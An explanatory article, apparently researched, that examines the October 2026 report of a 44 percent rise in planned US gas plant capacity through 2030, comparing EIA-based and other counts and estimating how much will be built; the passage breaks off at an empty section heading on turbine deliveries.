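# The report that US gas plant plans rose 44% as AI grew: what it measured and how to judge it

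## The October 2026 report and the terms needed to read it

In October 2026, news outlets covered an analysis of the power plants that companies plan to build in the United States. Two American environmental organizations, Environment America Research & Policy Center and Frontier Group, produced the analysis and an accompanying interactive map. They used a list of generators that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, updates every month. Their headline figure was a 44 percent rise, over eight months, in the natural gas capacity that developers plan to bring online through 2030. Natural gas is the largest source of American electricity. News outlets reported this rise alongside the growth of artificial intelligence, whose data centers use a great deal of power.

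Planned capacity means the combined maximum output of plants that developers have told the government they intend to build, or are already building, and that do not yet operate. The unit is the gigawatt (GW), a thousand megawatts (MW), which is about what one large nuclear reactor produces. In early 2023 the gas plans through 2030 came to 20.4 GW. By December 2025 they had reached 41.8 GW, and eight months later 60.4 GW. So the total nearly tripled in about three and a half years, and almost half of that growth came in the last eight months. Planned wind capacity, meanwhile, fell by 33.9 percent. Planned solar capacity stayed about flat and was still the largest source on the list. (Some outlets turned the 44 percent into a forecast for all the gas plants in the country, which is a different and much larger quantity.)

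The two groups also ranked the states. In a separate count from EIA data, *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), written for the Environmental Defense Fund, found roughly half of all planned fossil capacity in Texas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania. Texas came first for clean power as well. A single large project can move a state a long way up such a ranking. The largest project on the map in Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?* is a 4.5 GW gas plant on the site of the old Homer City coal plant in Pennsylvania. Its developers expect the gas plant to power a data center campus.

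### The publishers and their aims

Both organizations want the country to stop burning gas for power. Environment America Research & Policy Center says its one mission is to protect the natural world, and it has campaigned for clean energy door to door. The Center announced in an older release, *Public education effort for 100% renewable energy to reach 1.3 million households*, that it would send hundreds of canvassers from offices in 19 states and the District of Columbia.

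Frontier Group does research for the same family of organizations. According to The Public Interest Network's *Research that matters*, the network founded it in 1996 to give its research a permanent staff. Some of its past work is relevant here. The group counted proposed power plants in 2006, when one of its analysts co-wrote a report on 150 coal plants that companies had proposed around the country. A few years later its researchers noticed that state transport departments kept forecasting big increases in driving that never happened, and they wrote a well-publicized report about it.

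The October analysis also continues a series. For Earth Day 2026, the two organizations and a third, U.S. PIRG Education Fund, published a pair of research papers, which Frontier Group's *Data center growth threatens air quality and progress toward cleaner energy grid* (2026) summarizes. One of them used EIA data to document a revival of proposals for gas plants and a slowdown in coal plant closures. At the 2022 pace of closures, the grid would have been free of coal by 2040, but at the newer pace some coal plants would run until 2065. As with coal, part of the groups' worry about new gas plants is that a long-lived plant, once paid for, tends to keep running and emitting for decades, which analysts call lock-in. The groups asked policymakers for more energy efficiency and fewer barriers to clean energy, and they organized a petition for data centers to run entirely on renewable power. The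 U.S. PIRG spokesman described the data center demand behind the gas plans as "uncertain", and the groups were not claiming that all these plants are needed or will be built.

The publishers' aims are probably not much reason to doubt the raw totals. The EIA list is public, so anyone can download it and add up the gas plants. Taylor and Reolfi, who were also working for an environmental group, found similar trends, with fossil announcements rising since 2022 and growth in clean power slowing from a 2024 peak. An advocate's influence is more likely to show in the choices around the total, such as the starting month, the cut-off year and the figures placed next to it.

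### Capacity, energy and the two kinds of gas plant

A plant's capacity is the most power it can produce at one moment, while energy is what it produces over time. A 1 GW plant running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh), but no plant does that. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output divided by this maximum, and it varies greatly by type of plant.

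Cleanview expects the more efficient kind of gas plant to run for about two-thirds of the hours in a year. A 1 GW plant running at full power in those hours would generate about 5,800 GWh. A 1 GW solar farm would generate about 2,200 GWh at a capacity factor of around 25 percent, which is typical for the United States. Matching the gas plant's yearly output would therefore take roughly 2.7 GW of solar panels.

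In the October figures, clean power makes up most of the planned capacity. Taylor and Reolfi count 281.7 GW of it at the start of 2025, against 51.6 GW of fossil capacity. But after adjusting for capacity factors, they find that planned gas as of mid-2026 is comparable to planned solar and wind. Solar is therefore still the largest planned source by capacity, but it may not be the largest by energy, or only barely.

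A combined-cycle plant, the more efficient kind of gas plant, burns gas in a turbine much like a jet engine, and the turbine drives a generator. The plant then uses the hot exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. The best of these plants turn about 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. A simple-cycle plant has only the first turbine and lets the heat escape, so it converts about 40 percent. It costs less to build and can start within minutes, and utilities mostly use such plants as peakers, which run for the few hours when demand is highest. In Cleanview's count, 63 percent of planned gas projects were combined-cycle plants and 34 percent were peakers. A gigawatt of peakers that ran for a tenth of the year would generate under 900 GWh, less than a sixth of the combined-cycle figure, though a gigawatt of either type adds the same amount to a total such as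 60.4 GW.

The division of labor is less strict than it sounds. *Beyond Baseload* (Pogue, Foster and colleagues, 2026), a review by attorneys at the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, describes newer combined-cycle plants as load-following, meaning their operators raise and lower output as demand and the supply of wind and solar power change. A typical plant is expected to run two-thirds of the hours, but a given plant could run much more or less.

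Grid planners also work with available capacity, the part of a plant's capacity that they count on when the grid is under strain. A solar farm produces nothing on a dark winter evening. A gas plant is dispatchable, which means an operator can turn it up on demand, so planners count much more of its capacity, though not all, because machinery breaks down and gas supplies can freeze. Taylor and Reolfi see these ways of counting capacity as one reason utilities have turned back to fossil plants.

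Data centers add to that pull because their servers run day and night, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on AI chips loses money whenever the chips sit idle. Argus Media's *Texas leads US push to power data centers with gas* (2026) attributes the gas boom in Texas partly to this need for constant power. The other part of the explanation is that developers are in a hurry. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years for an electricity supply in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and finds that developers care far more about speed than about the price of power.

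### On the grid and behind the meter

A data center can buy electricity from the grid, which is supplied by a shared pool of plants, or have a plant of its own. Engineers call a data center's own plant behind-the-meter because its power reaches the customer without passing through the utility's meter. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that developers in Pennsylvania plan about 14 GW of large gas plants that would feed data centers directly instead of sharing their output with homes and businesses.

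Developers choose these projects mostly for speed. According to Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026), they can get permits for some of the projects and build them without the approval of utilities or the regional operators that keep the grid reliable. They also use whatever machines they can get. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) lists trailer-mounted generators, piston engines, and turbines originally designed for aircraft and warships.

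The October analysis leaves out off-grid plants. The research firm Cleanview counts 97 GW of behind-the-meter generation at around 60 planned data centers, according to AFP. Fortune cites 126 GW of planned on-site gas capacity, from the energy researchers at BloombergNEF. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, counts 74 plants with about 143 GW, according to Argus Media. Martos, of the research organization Global Energy Monitor, gives the highest figure, 189 GW of gas capacity in development to power data centers directly. These tallies all date from July and August 2026, and they differ because the compilers used different criteria. For example, Global Energy Monitor includes projects that a company has only announced, while the Environmental Integrity Project concentrated on plants of 100 MW or more. Even the lowest tally is well above the 60.4 GW in the October analysis.

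Very little of this capacity exists yet. AFP puts the behind-the-meter capacity now running at about 2 GW nationwide, most of it at Elon Musk's company xAI. Companies had announced more than 40 GW in Texas by August. Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, written after the November 2026 election, counts 24 GW there with permits and only about 3 GW operating or under construction. Gas plants now running in Texas total about 84 GW, so the permitted plants would be a large addition if built. Fortune warns of "phantom projects" among the national proposals.

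### How a plant gets onto the EIA list

The list is the Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory. EIA's *New database provides monthly inventory and status of U.S. electric generating plants* (2015) introduced it as a way to follow generators month by month as companies add or retire them. The inventory uses data from two surveys, and the difference between them matters when comparing one month with another.

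Federal law requires plant owners and developers to answer the annual survey, Form EIA-860, if the generators at a site total 1 MW or more and the site is connected to the grid. A data center that has its own plant but keeps a grid connection as backup can therefore fall within the survey. The 1 MW threshold is for nameplate capacity, which EIA defines as the sum of the maximum ratings on the generators' nameplates. The survey also covers planned units, up to ten years before they begin commercial operation, depending on the type of plant, according to a notice renewing EIA's surveys (EIA, 2025).

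The monthly survey, Form EIA-860M, is much narrower. The only new generators it covers are those due to start within about the next 12 months. EIA's *Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory* (2026) explains that EIA combines the two surveys with its own research on new units to estimate which generators are operating and which are due to start soon.

Suppose a company decides to build a 600 MW combined-cycle plant in Louisiana and hopes to open it in June 2029. In January or February, the company reports the plant's type, fuel, capacity and expected start date on the next annual form. It also gives the plant one of these status codes from EIA's instructions:

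| Code | Stage of the project |
|---|---|
| P | Planned; the developer has not begun on regulatory approvals |
| L | Approvals pending; no construction |
| T | Approvals in hand; no construction, though site preparation may have started |
| U | Under construction, half complete or less |
| V | Under construction, more than half complete |
| TS | Construction complete, but not yet in commercial operation |
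| OP | Operating |
| IP | Canceled, postponed indefinitely or dropped from the company's plans |

A 600 MW project can therefore enter the list at P before its developer has applied for any permits, and it adds as much to the planned total as a 600 MW project at stage V with its turbines already in place. The percentages under U and V refer to construction time, not money spent.

The Louisiana company would normally update its entry once a year, in its annual filing, until the plant's opening was close enough for the monthly form to cover it. From then on, EIA would send it the monthly form with the details already filled in, and the company would correct whatever had changed. An older edition of that form listed four reasons for a change (financial, equipment, permitting, other), and EIA estimated that it would take 18 minutes to complete. EIA's estimate for the annual form is 16 hours.

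As a result, news about plants that are years from starting tends to reach the list in batches. The eight months from December 2025 to August 2026 include a filing season for the annual survey, and EIA (2026) released early results from it on June 9. Most gas plants with start dates from 2028 to 2030 would have entered the list through that survey or EIA's own research. Some of the increase from 41.8 to 60.4 GW may therefore reflect decisions that companies made well before December and reported only in the new year. It is hard to tell how much from the totals alone.

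For planned units, the inventory records what companies intend to build and is not a forecast. EIA tells companies that these entries should reflect "the most up to date information available to the respondent", but it does not attach a probability to each project. A developer may sincerely report a 2029 opening and then fail to get a turbine, a loan or a customer. EIA publishes its forecasts separately, using models of demand, fuel prices and construction costs.

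The planned total is also a net figure. It rises when developers add projects, enlarge them or bring their start dates forward to 2030 or earlier. It falls when developers cancel projects or delay them past 2030, and also when a plant opens, because the plant then moves from the planned list to the operating one. A wind farm that starts generating therefore lowers the planned total as much as a cancelled one of the same size.

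## Finding out what rose by 44%

The 44 percent comes from comparing two editions of the EIA list. Planned gas capacity through 2030 rose from 41.8 GW in December 2025 to 60.4 GW in August 2026. The difference is 18.6 GW, which is 44 percent of 41.8.

If developers built every plant in the October total on time, they would add 60.4 GW to the US gas fleet, meaning all the gas-fired plants now operating in the country, and enlarge it by about 11 percent. This percentage assumes a fleet of about 565 GW, based on Martos (2026), who counts 378 GW of gas capacity in development for Global Energy Monitor and estimates that building all of it would enlarge the fleet by roughly two-thirds. The 18.6 GW increase in plans since December is about 3 percent of the fleet. Making the fleet 44 percent larger would take roughly 250 GW of new plants, about four times the October total.

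The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives a slightly lower figure for the fleet in its *Monthly Energy Review* (2026), 515.2 GW for April 2026. *When It Comes to Electricity Capacity, the Market is Telling Us*, from the renewable energy trade group ACORE, is consistent with that figure. It puts gas at 39 percent of more than 1,300 GW of operating capacity, or at least 507 GW. Most of the gap between 515 and 565 GW probably comes from how each compiler measures a plant. EIA's table uses net summer capacity, which is what a plant can deliver in hot weather after powering its own equipment, and gas turbines lose output when the air is hot. Global Energy Monitor also includes some plants that burn only oil. Using EIA's fleet figure as the denominator changes the answers only slightly, to 12 percent and 4 percent.

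These percentages leave out retirements. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that owners plan to close 4.6 GW of gas capacity in 2026, almost 1 percent of the fleet. At that pace, about 20 GW would close by the end of 2030, and the fleet would grow by about 40 GW, or 7 percent. But owners have been delaying closures lately, and the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026) suggests that they may keep doing this. Actual growth could therefore be closer to 11 percent.

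Past growth is another reason to doubt that the fleet will be 44 percent larger by 2030. During the gas boom of the early 2000s, the fleet grew from 219.6 GW at the end of 2000 to 383.1 GW at the end of 2005, or about 33 GW a year. Over the ten years to December 2025, it grew by about 7 GW a year. Adding 250 GW between August 2026 and the end of 2030 would require growth of almost 60 GW a year.

Texas, the state with the most planned gas capacity, can help check whether the 44 percent could mean growth in the national fleet. It has about 20 GW of planned grid-connected gas plants and about 84 GW in operation, so building everything planned would enlarge its fleet by nearly a quarter. The rest of the country has about 40 GW planned and about 480 GW in operation, so its fleet would grow by 8 percent. For the national fleet to grow by 44 percent while the Texas fleet grew by 24 percent, the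 fleet in the rest of the country would have to grow by 48 percent.

### From plans to fleet

Small changes of wording can turn the true statement into the false one. Suppose a reporter writes that planned gas capacity through 2030 has risen 44 percent since December, and an editor cuts "since December" to save space. "Through 2030" described when the plants are due to open, but now it seems to describe the period of the rise. Someone who shortens the sentence again may write that developers plan to raise gas capacity 44 percent through 2030. Although this sounds like the same claim, the 44 percent now applies to more than 500 GW of working plants instead of 41.8 GW of plans.

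The false version was also easy to believe because other groups had published similar numbers about the fleet. In *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world* (Martos, 2026), a January report, Global Energy Monitor counted 252 GW in development and said the fleet would grow by nearly 50 percent if developers built all of it. In February, the Sierra Club (2026), an environmental organization, gave almost the same percentage for its own tracker of planned gas plants. Both percentages are measured against the existing fleet, so a reader who remembered them would have had little reason to question a 44 percent increase in the fleet.

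Reporters made related mistakes with the same kind of data earlier in the year. Storrow (2026), in *Trump and AI spark a natural gas boom*, wrote that EIA had nearly tripled its "prediction" for new gas plants. The trade news service Industrial Info Resources ran much the same story ten days later. Wiseman (2026), in *EIA Triples U.S. Projected Natural Gas-Fired Power Generation Growth Through 2030*, described the rise as projected growth, and then quoted an EIA spokesperson who said that the numbers came from the plans of owners and operators "rather than a projection or forecast". (The first version of the article also had megawatts where it should have had gigawatts, an error of a factor of a thousand.)

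In Global Energy Monitor's August count, the US pipeline of gas projects grew by 50 percent in the first half of the year, from 252 to 378 GW. Only the part meant to power data centers directly nearly doubled. Another error was the claim in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) that the whole pipeline had doubled.

In all of these cases, the underlying numbers were sound, but the reporter misunderstood what they measured. Converting the percentage to gigawatts usually helps catch this mistake. Growth of 44 percent in the fleet would require about 250 GW of new plants, but the October analysis includes only 60.4 GW.

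### What moves a planned total

The 18.6 GW is a net change, so very different events could have produced it. Developers might have added 25 GW of projects while finishing 5 GW, cancelling 1 GW and delaying 0.4 GW past 2030. Or they might have added 35 GW, with the same completions and cancellations, and delayed 10.4 GW past 2030. Both give 18.6 GW, but in the second case a much larger share of the planned capacity is running late.

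The December list had 6.3 GW of gas capacity due to open in 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). EIA's figure for the operating fleet rose by 3.1 GW between December and April, after retirements. So 3 to 6 GW probably left the planned list because the plants were finished. For the list to end up 18.6 GW higher, developers would have had to add roughly 22 to 25 GW, and more if they also cancelled or delayed projects. Cancellations were probably small, since developers dropped only 1.5 GW of planned fossil capacity in all of 2025, according to Taylor and Reolfi.

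Delays are harder to estimate, and the 2030 cut-off makes the total sensitive to them. In their report for the Environmental Defense Fund, Taylor and Reolfi found about 285 GW of planned capacity of all kinds. EconoTimes' *U.S. Developers Expand Fossil Power Plans Despite Wind, Solar Cost Edge* (2026) reports that about 30 percent of this, or 85 GW, is fossil capacity, and that 68 GW of fossil capacity is due to open from 2026 through 2030. That leaves around 17 GW due after 2030, nearly all of it in 2031. If the developer of a 1 GW plant moves its opening from December 2030 to January 2031, the October total falls by 1 GW even though the plant is still being built. Moving an opening from 2031 into 2030 raises it. The published totals don't show how much of the 18.6 GW came from such changes.

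The monthly EIA files give each generator an identifying number, so anyone with a spreadsheet could match the December and August lists unit by unit and sort the differences into new projects, changed dates, changed sizes, completions and cancellations. A few of the differences would be corrections, because EIA fixes errors in later editions without announcing them.

Additions and withdrawals can each be far larger than the net change they produce. Rives and Dlin (2026), reporters at the data company S&P Global, cite figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on the queues in which power projects of all kinds wait for a grid connection. In 2025 developers withdrew more than 750 GW of projects from these queues and requested connections for 600 GW of new ones, a net loss of about 150 GW from these two flows.

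### When the increase happened

The Environmental Defense Fund also publishes quarterly updates with the research firm Atlas Public Policy. According to REGlobal's summary of the update for the first quarter of 2026, planned gas projects grew by 20.7 GW in those three months. The Fund found that fossil capacity due to open from 2026 through 2030 rose by 21 GW over the first half of the year. The two figures differ slightly in scope, since the first covers gas plants whatever their start date and the second includes a small amount of other fossil fuel. But nearly all of the increase appears to have come before April.

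That is also the filing season for EIA's annual survey, so part of the jump may be older decisions reported at once. Extrapolating the 44 percent rise in eight months to 74 percent a year would be a mistake. Another jump may not appear until companies file again in early 2027.

S&P Global's separate list shows a similar slowdown. Rives and Dlin report 156.9 GW of planned fossil capacity in the second quarter of 2026, 1 percent more than in the first, after double-digit growth in every quarter since May 2024. Analysts gave them several possible reasons. Companies may have shifted from announcing projects to getting permits and finance for those already announced. Local bans on data centers were also spreading, and one communications consultant thought announcing a gas plant had become bad publicity in an election year.

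The 1 percent rise is compatible with the 44 percent rise because it covers only one quarter. S&P Global (2025) listed 119.6 GW at the end of September 2025, and the total rose by 31 percent over the following nine months, which is a fairer comparison with the 44 percent. The analysts also warned against reading much into a single quarter.

### Three totals from the same EIA data

People using the same EIA data get different totals. The October analysis puts gas capacity through 2030 at 60.4 GW. Wiseman gets 66 GW from EIA's June 25 list, and the Environmental Defense Fund counts 68 GW of fossil capacity, nearly all of it gas.

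The Fund's total for plants opening from 2026 through 2030 rose from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 68 GW in mid-2026, an increase of 45 percent. This nearly matches the October analysis, which a different team did, so it is a useful check on the headline.

The October totals are also 89 percent of the Fund's at both dates (41.8 against 47 GW, and 60.4 against 68 GW). We would expect a constant ratio if the two teams had added up almost the same plants but measured their capacity differently. Taylor and Reolfi use nameplate capacity. EIA's files also list each generator's net summer capacity, which is usually somewhat lower for gas plants. If the October analysis used net summer capacity, that would explain most of the gap, and EIA's 515 GW would be the right fleet total to divide by. The constant ratio could be partly luck, though, because the Fund's figures are rounded and cover other fossil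 fuels.

Wiseman's figure of only 23 GW for the EIA list in mid-2025 is hard to reconcile with Taylor and Reolfi's 51.6 GW of planned fossil capacity at the start of that year. Taylor and Reolfi count plants due after 2030 and draw on the annual survey as well as the monthly list, which may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Growth since 2025 therefore depends on which figures are used. Planned capacity nearly triples from 23 to 66 GW, but rises by only about two-thirds from 51.6 GW to the Fund's 85 GW or so in mid-2026.

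### The wider counts

The other published counts do not depend on EIA's forms, and most are much larger. S&P Global's list covers plants in planning or early construction, and 222 of the 237 plants on it would burn gas. The Sierra Club's tracker lists 271 GW at more than 480 plants in 42 states, according to Common Dreams' *A Massive Buildout of Data Centers Powered by Gas*.

Two more counts, one by the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) and one by Cleanview, cover only plants that would power data centers. Argus Media reports that 32 of the 74 plants in the Environmental Integrity Project's count are in Texas. The group also urged skepticism about the whole wave of proposals.

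The percentages in this table show how much each count would add to a 565 GW fleet if developers built everything and closed nothing.

| Count | Date | GW (share of fleet) | Scope | Stages included | End year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October analysis | August 2026 | 60.4 (11%) | Grid-connected gas plants on the EIA list | Planned, under construction | 2030 |
| Environmental Defense Fund, from EconoTimes | Mid-2026 | 68 (12%) | Fossil plants on the EIA list, nearly all gas | Planned, under construction | 2030 |
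| Cleanview, from AFP | August 2026 | 97 (17%) | Behind-the-meter generation at about 60 data centers | Planned | Early 2030s |
| Environmental Integrity Project, from Argus Media | July 2026 | 143 (25%) | 74 gas plants powering data centers directly | Planned | None given |
| S&P Global, from Rives and Dlin | Mid-2026 | 156.9 (28%) | Fossil plants, about 98% gas | Planned, early construction | 2030 in its 2025 count |
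| Global Energy Monitor, from Martos | January 2026 | 252 (45%) | Gas and oil units of 50 MW or more | Announced, pre-construction, construction | None |
| Sierra Club, from Common Dreams | February 2026 | 271 (48%) | Gas plants in 42 states | Planned | None given |
| Global Energy Monitor, from Martos | August 2026 | 378 (67%) | Gas and oil units of 50 MW or more | Announced, pre-construction, construction | None |

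So some counts imply that the fleet would grow by about half or two-thirds if every project went ahead, but the 44 percent comes from a different count.

### Why Global Energy Monitor's total is six times larger

Half of Global Energy Monitor's 378 GW is for plants that would power data centers directly. The October analysis leaves out off-grid plants, so it probably omits most of these. Subtracting all of them still leaves 189 GW, about three times the October total.

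Much of the remainder is at an early stage. Martos counts 52 GW under construction nationwide, of which 16.9 GW is for data centers, so only about 35 GW of the other 189 GW is under construction. The rest is projects that developers have announced or are preparing. Developers may not have reported some of these to EIA yet, and they expect to open others after 2030. Global Energy Monitor's total has no end year, so it still includes a project that is delayed from 2030 to 2032, whereas the October total would lose it. This difference could matter a good deal, because Martos reports that developers pushed back the start year of roughly 45 GW of early-stage capacity in the first half of 2026, apparently worldwide.

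The subtraction is only approximate, because the data center plants and the EIA list can overlap. Global Energy Monitor's January report described data center plants as on-site generation that works independently of the public grid. Its August report described them as any plants built mainly to serve data centers, whether behind the meter or "dedicated". A dedicated plant could have a grid connection and also appear on the EIA list. The broader description may also explain part of the near-doubling in data center capacity between the two reports, though the totals don't show how much.

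The Environmental Defense Fund's 45 percent supports the 44 percent much better than the 50 percent rise in Global Energy Monitor's count does, because the Fund measured nearly the same thing. Global Energy Monitor's count rose by 127 GW, while the 44 percent is a rise of 18.6 GW. Roughly 90 GW of the 127 GW came from plants for data centers. Engines, which are faster to get than large turbines, made up 36 GW of that increase.

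The starting point matters too. *Proposed gas-fired power plants in the United States rise* (Martos), an earlier report, gives Global Energy Monitor's count of capacity in development as just over 85 GW. That total nearly tripled during 2025, then rose by half in early 2026.

### Explaining the other gaps

The Sierra Club's 271 GW is within 8 percent of Global Energy Monitor's January figure. Both are far above the EIA-based totals, and the ranking of states may help explain why. After Texas, the Sierra Club's leading states are Georgia, Indiana, Virginia, Missouri and Arizona, while the EIA list's leading states for fossil plants are Texas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania. According to Common Dreams, Southern Company, which owns utilities in Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi, plans more than 20 GW of gas plants by itself, equal to a third of the October total for the whole country. The Sierra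 Club's tracker probably includes many plants from utilities' long-range plans that have not reached the EIA list or are due after 2030.

S&P Global's total is harder to explain, because its 2025 count had the same end year as the October analysis, and nearly all of it is gas. If its count still stops at 2030, neither the fuel nor the end year can explain why its list is more than twice as long as the EIA-based ones. The most likely explanation is that S&P Global adds projects when companies announce them, without waiting for a survey form, and includes some plants built for data centers.

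The three data center counts run from 97 to 189 GW. Many of the projects are so large that a compiler's rule for when an announcement is solid enough to count can easily move the total by tens of gigawatts. Cleanview recently added a 7.5 GW plant in Texas that will power Amazon data centers, and the Environmental Integrity Project's 74 plants average 1.9 GW each. Including or leaving out a couple of dozen plants of that average size would account for the 46 GW difference between the Environmental Integrity Project's total and Global Energy Monitor's. Size thresholds explain little of the variation. The Environmental Integrity Project concentrated on plants of 100 MW or more and Global Energy Monitor starts at 50 MW, but it would take at least 460 plants of under 100 MW to make up that difference, and the projects in these counts are usually much bigger.

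Compilers also disagree on what counts as construction. An S&P Global analyst told Rives and Dlin that about 55 GW of generating capacity at data centers in North America was in the initial stages of construction. Global Energy Monitor lists 16.9 GW under construction for data centers in the United States. The S&P figure covers a larger area and may include other fuels, since about 80 percent of such capacity runs on gas, but these differences would not fully explain the 38 GW gap. The "initial stages" may well include sites where crews have only cleared the land.

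### Choosing a count

The October analysis and the Environmental Defense Fund's count are the best sources for estimating how much new gas capacity could be supplying the public grid by 2030, because they cover plants whose developers have filed details with the government and they have an end year. For the plants now on the list, both figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, but developers could still add plants that open before 2031.

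Those totals are badly incomplete for someone interested in air pollution near data centers, or in how much gas the technology companies want to burn. Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW and the Environmental Integrity Project's 143 GW are better for that, if treated as ambitions. Nearly a quarter of the data center projects in Global Energy Monitor's tracker have no start year, and more than half have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Cleanview's 97 GW is the most conservative of the three estimates.

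Readers can use S&P Global's quarterly series to judge whether plans are still growing. Global Energy Monitor's 52 GW under construction is the best single figure for what developers have committed to so far, and it includes plants for data centers. It is about 9 percent of the fleet and a little less than the October total, though the two figures cover partly different plants.

Adding the counts together is not safe. Combining the October total with Global Energy Monitor's data center plants gives about 249 GW, which happens to be 44 percent of the fleet, but that sum would count some plants twice and mix projects due by 2030 with others that have no date.

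## Estimating how much planned gas capacity will be running by 2030

Probably between 30 and 45 GW of the 60.4 GW in the October analysis will be running by the end of 2030. The range is wide because developers have recently cancelled very few of the gas projects on the EIA list, but over the longer run most power plants proposed in the United States have never opened.

A rough estimate starts by sorting the projects by stage, since a half-built plant is much more likely to open than one without permits, and applying a completion or cancellation rate to each group. The next step is to check whether turbines could arrive in time for the planned start dates. Estimating growth in the fleet also requires subtracting the old plants that owners will close. The EIA files are enough for sorting the projects and applying the rates, but they don't show who has ordered a turbine, so the turbine check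 depends on what manufacturers and developers have announced.

### Plants under construction

The 52 GW that Martos counts as under construction is more than twice what China is building. It is also 76 percent more than six months earlier, which implies about 30 GW at the start of 2026. But Axios calculates that about 86 percent of Global Energy Monitor's US pipeline is still at the announced or pre-construction stage.

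The share under construction should be much higher for the October list. About 35 GW of the 52 GW is not for data centers, and if all of it is on the EIA list, more than half of the 60.4 GW has broken ground. The share could be even higher, because utilities proposed some of the data center plants, according to Heatmap News' *The U.S. Is Building Natural Gas Power Twice as Fast as China* (2026), and those plants would normally connect to the grid. It could also be lower, because compilers disagree on what counts as construction. Adding up the capacity listed under the EIA's construction codes (U, V and TS) would give the actual share.

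### Cancellation and completion rates

The most encouraging evidence for developers comes from Taylor and Reolfi, who used the EIA data to see what happened during 2025 to the fossil projects planned at the start of that year. Developers cancelled 1.5 of 51.6 GW, or 2.9 percent. Fossil cancellations had already dropped in 2024, and they stayed low through the first half of 2026. (Wind and solar projects had higher rates.)

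Longer records show much lower completion rates. In *America's big but uncertain gas boom*, McCarthy cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that 75 percent of the capacity seeking a grid connection, across all types of power plant, has historically dropped out. Michael Thomas, the founder of Cleanview, told Axios that around 30 percent of proposed US gas projects have reached commercial operation. He expects only 20 to 25 percent of the current pipeline to do so, because so many of the projects depend on uncertain data centers.

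The 2.9 percent is a rate for one year, while the other figures cover a project's whole life. That difference explains only part of the gap. If developers cancelled 2.9 percent of the remaining projects each year, 89 percent would survive after four years. For only 30 percent to survive, they would have to cancel about 26 percent each year.

Most of the remaining gap probably exists because the lists include different projects. A connection request can be an early and fairly cheap way to find out whether a site would work, and a developer may file several requests while intending to build one plant. The EIA asks for actual plans, though its list contains some speculative ones.

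S&P Global (2025) reported that developers cancelled about 7 GW of planned gas capacity between the first and second quarters of 2025, while the total on its list rose from 80 to 106 GW. Those cancellations are several times what Taylor and Reolfi found for all of 2025. S&P Global's list is longer and probably also includes projects that fail before developers report them on an EIA form.

One good reason not to extend the 2.9 percent rate to 2030 is that many projects on the list are too new to have had much time to fail. Planned gas capacity grew by 20.7 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to REGlobal, so around a third of the October total may have been on the list for less than a year. The developer of a project that is a few months old may not yet have asked a bank for a loan or a manufacturer for a delivery date, and many projects stop at those points.

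The 2025 rate also comes from an unusually good year for gas, when forecasts of electricity demand were rising and the federal government was supporting fossil plants. A fall in demand for AI could raise cancellations quickly. A struggling developer also has little reason to report a cancellation when it can give EIA a later start date and wait, so some projects that will never open are probably still listed as delayed.

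### The RAND estimate

RAND's *How Much More Power Can the U.S. Grid Provide for AI?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, which people may quote against the October figures. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, started with 1,086 GW of planned projects of all kinds and estimated that the grid could add 33 GW of reliable power by 2030 for large customers that need electricity around the clock. The summary draws on RAND's peer-reviewed report *Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (2025), which RAND paid for from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

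The reduction has three parts:

| Step | All sources (GW) | Gas (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 1,015 | 64 |
| Capacity expected to be completed | 151 | 19 |
| Available capacity of the completed plants | 77 | 14 |
| Available capacity after retirements | 33 | 2 |

(RAND's text starts from 1,086 GW but its table by energy source has 1,015 GW. Both end at 33 GW.)

The largest cut is for projects that developers will probably abandon. The researchers multiplied each region's total for plants waiting for a grid connection by the share of such plants completed in the past. This leaves 15 percent of the overall total. Gas keeps 30 percent, the highest share of any large category, which matches the historical rate that Thomas gives.

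RAND then converted the completed plants' capacity to available capacity. It allowed for power lost in transmission and used effective load-carrying capability, which is roughly the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that a plant could replace. This reduced solar from 42 GW to 5 GW, but gas only from 19 GW to 14 GW.

Finally, the researchers subtracted the available capacity of plants that owners planned to close from 2025 through 2030. Of the 44 GW of closures, 31 GW is coal and 12 GW is gas. After its closures, gas has a net gain of 2 GW.

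The October total is comparable to the 19 GW figure, because both measure the capacity of new plants before subtracting retirements. The 2 GW figure subtracts retirements, so it doesn't mean developers will build only 2 GW of gas plants. If RAND's 30 percent completion rate held for the October list, about 18 GW would open.

Even the 19 GW looks too low now. RAND used connection requests from October 2024 and EIA data from August 2024, before most of the increase in gas plans. Utilities installed about 4.5 GW of gas capacity in 2025, according to Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) figures cited in a post by the American Energy Alliance (2026), a free-market advocacy group. The fleet then grew by 3.1 GW by April 2026. Owners had built about 40 percent of RAND's six-year total in sixteen months, and far more than the remaining 60 percent was already under construction.

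The retirement figure also now looks too high. Taylor and Reolfi found that less than 1 GW of coal capacity retired in 2025, the least since 2009. If retirements stay that low, the grid will have more capacity in 2030 than RAND estimated, but the extra capacity will come from old coal plants rather than new gas plants.

RAND's regional results are still useful because they show that the national result depends heavily on Texas continuing to attract new plants. RAND estimates that Texas gains 59 GW of available capacity while the rest of the country loses about 26 GW. More than half of the Texas gain is from projects that nobody had proposed when RAND collected its data.

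### Turbine deliveries

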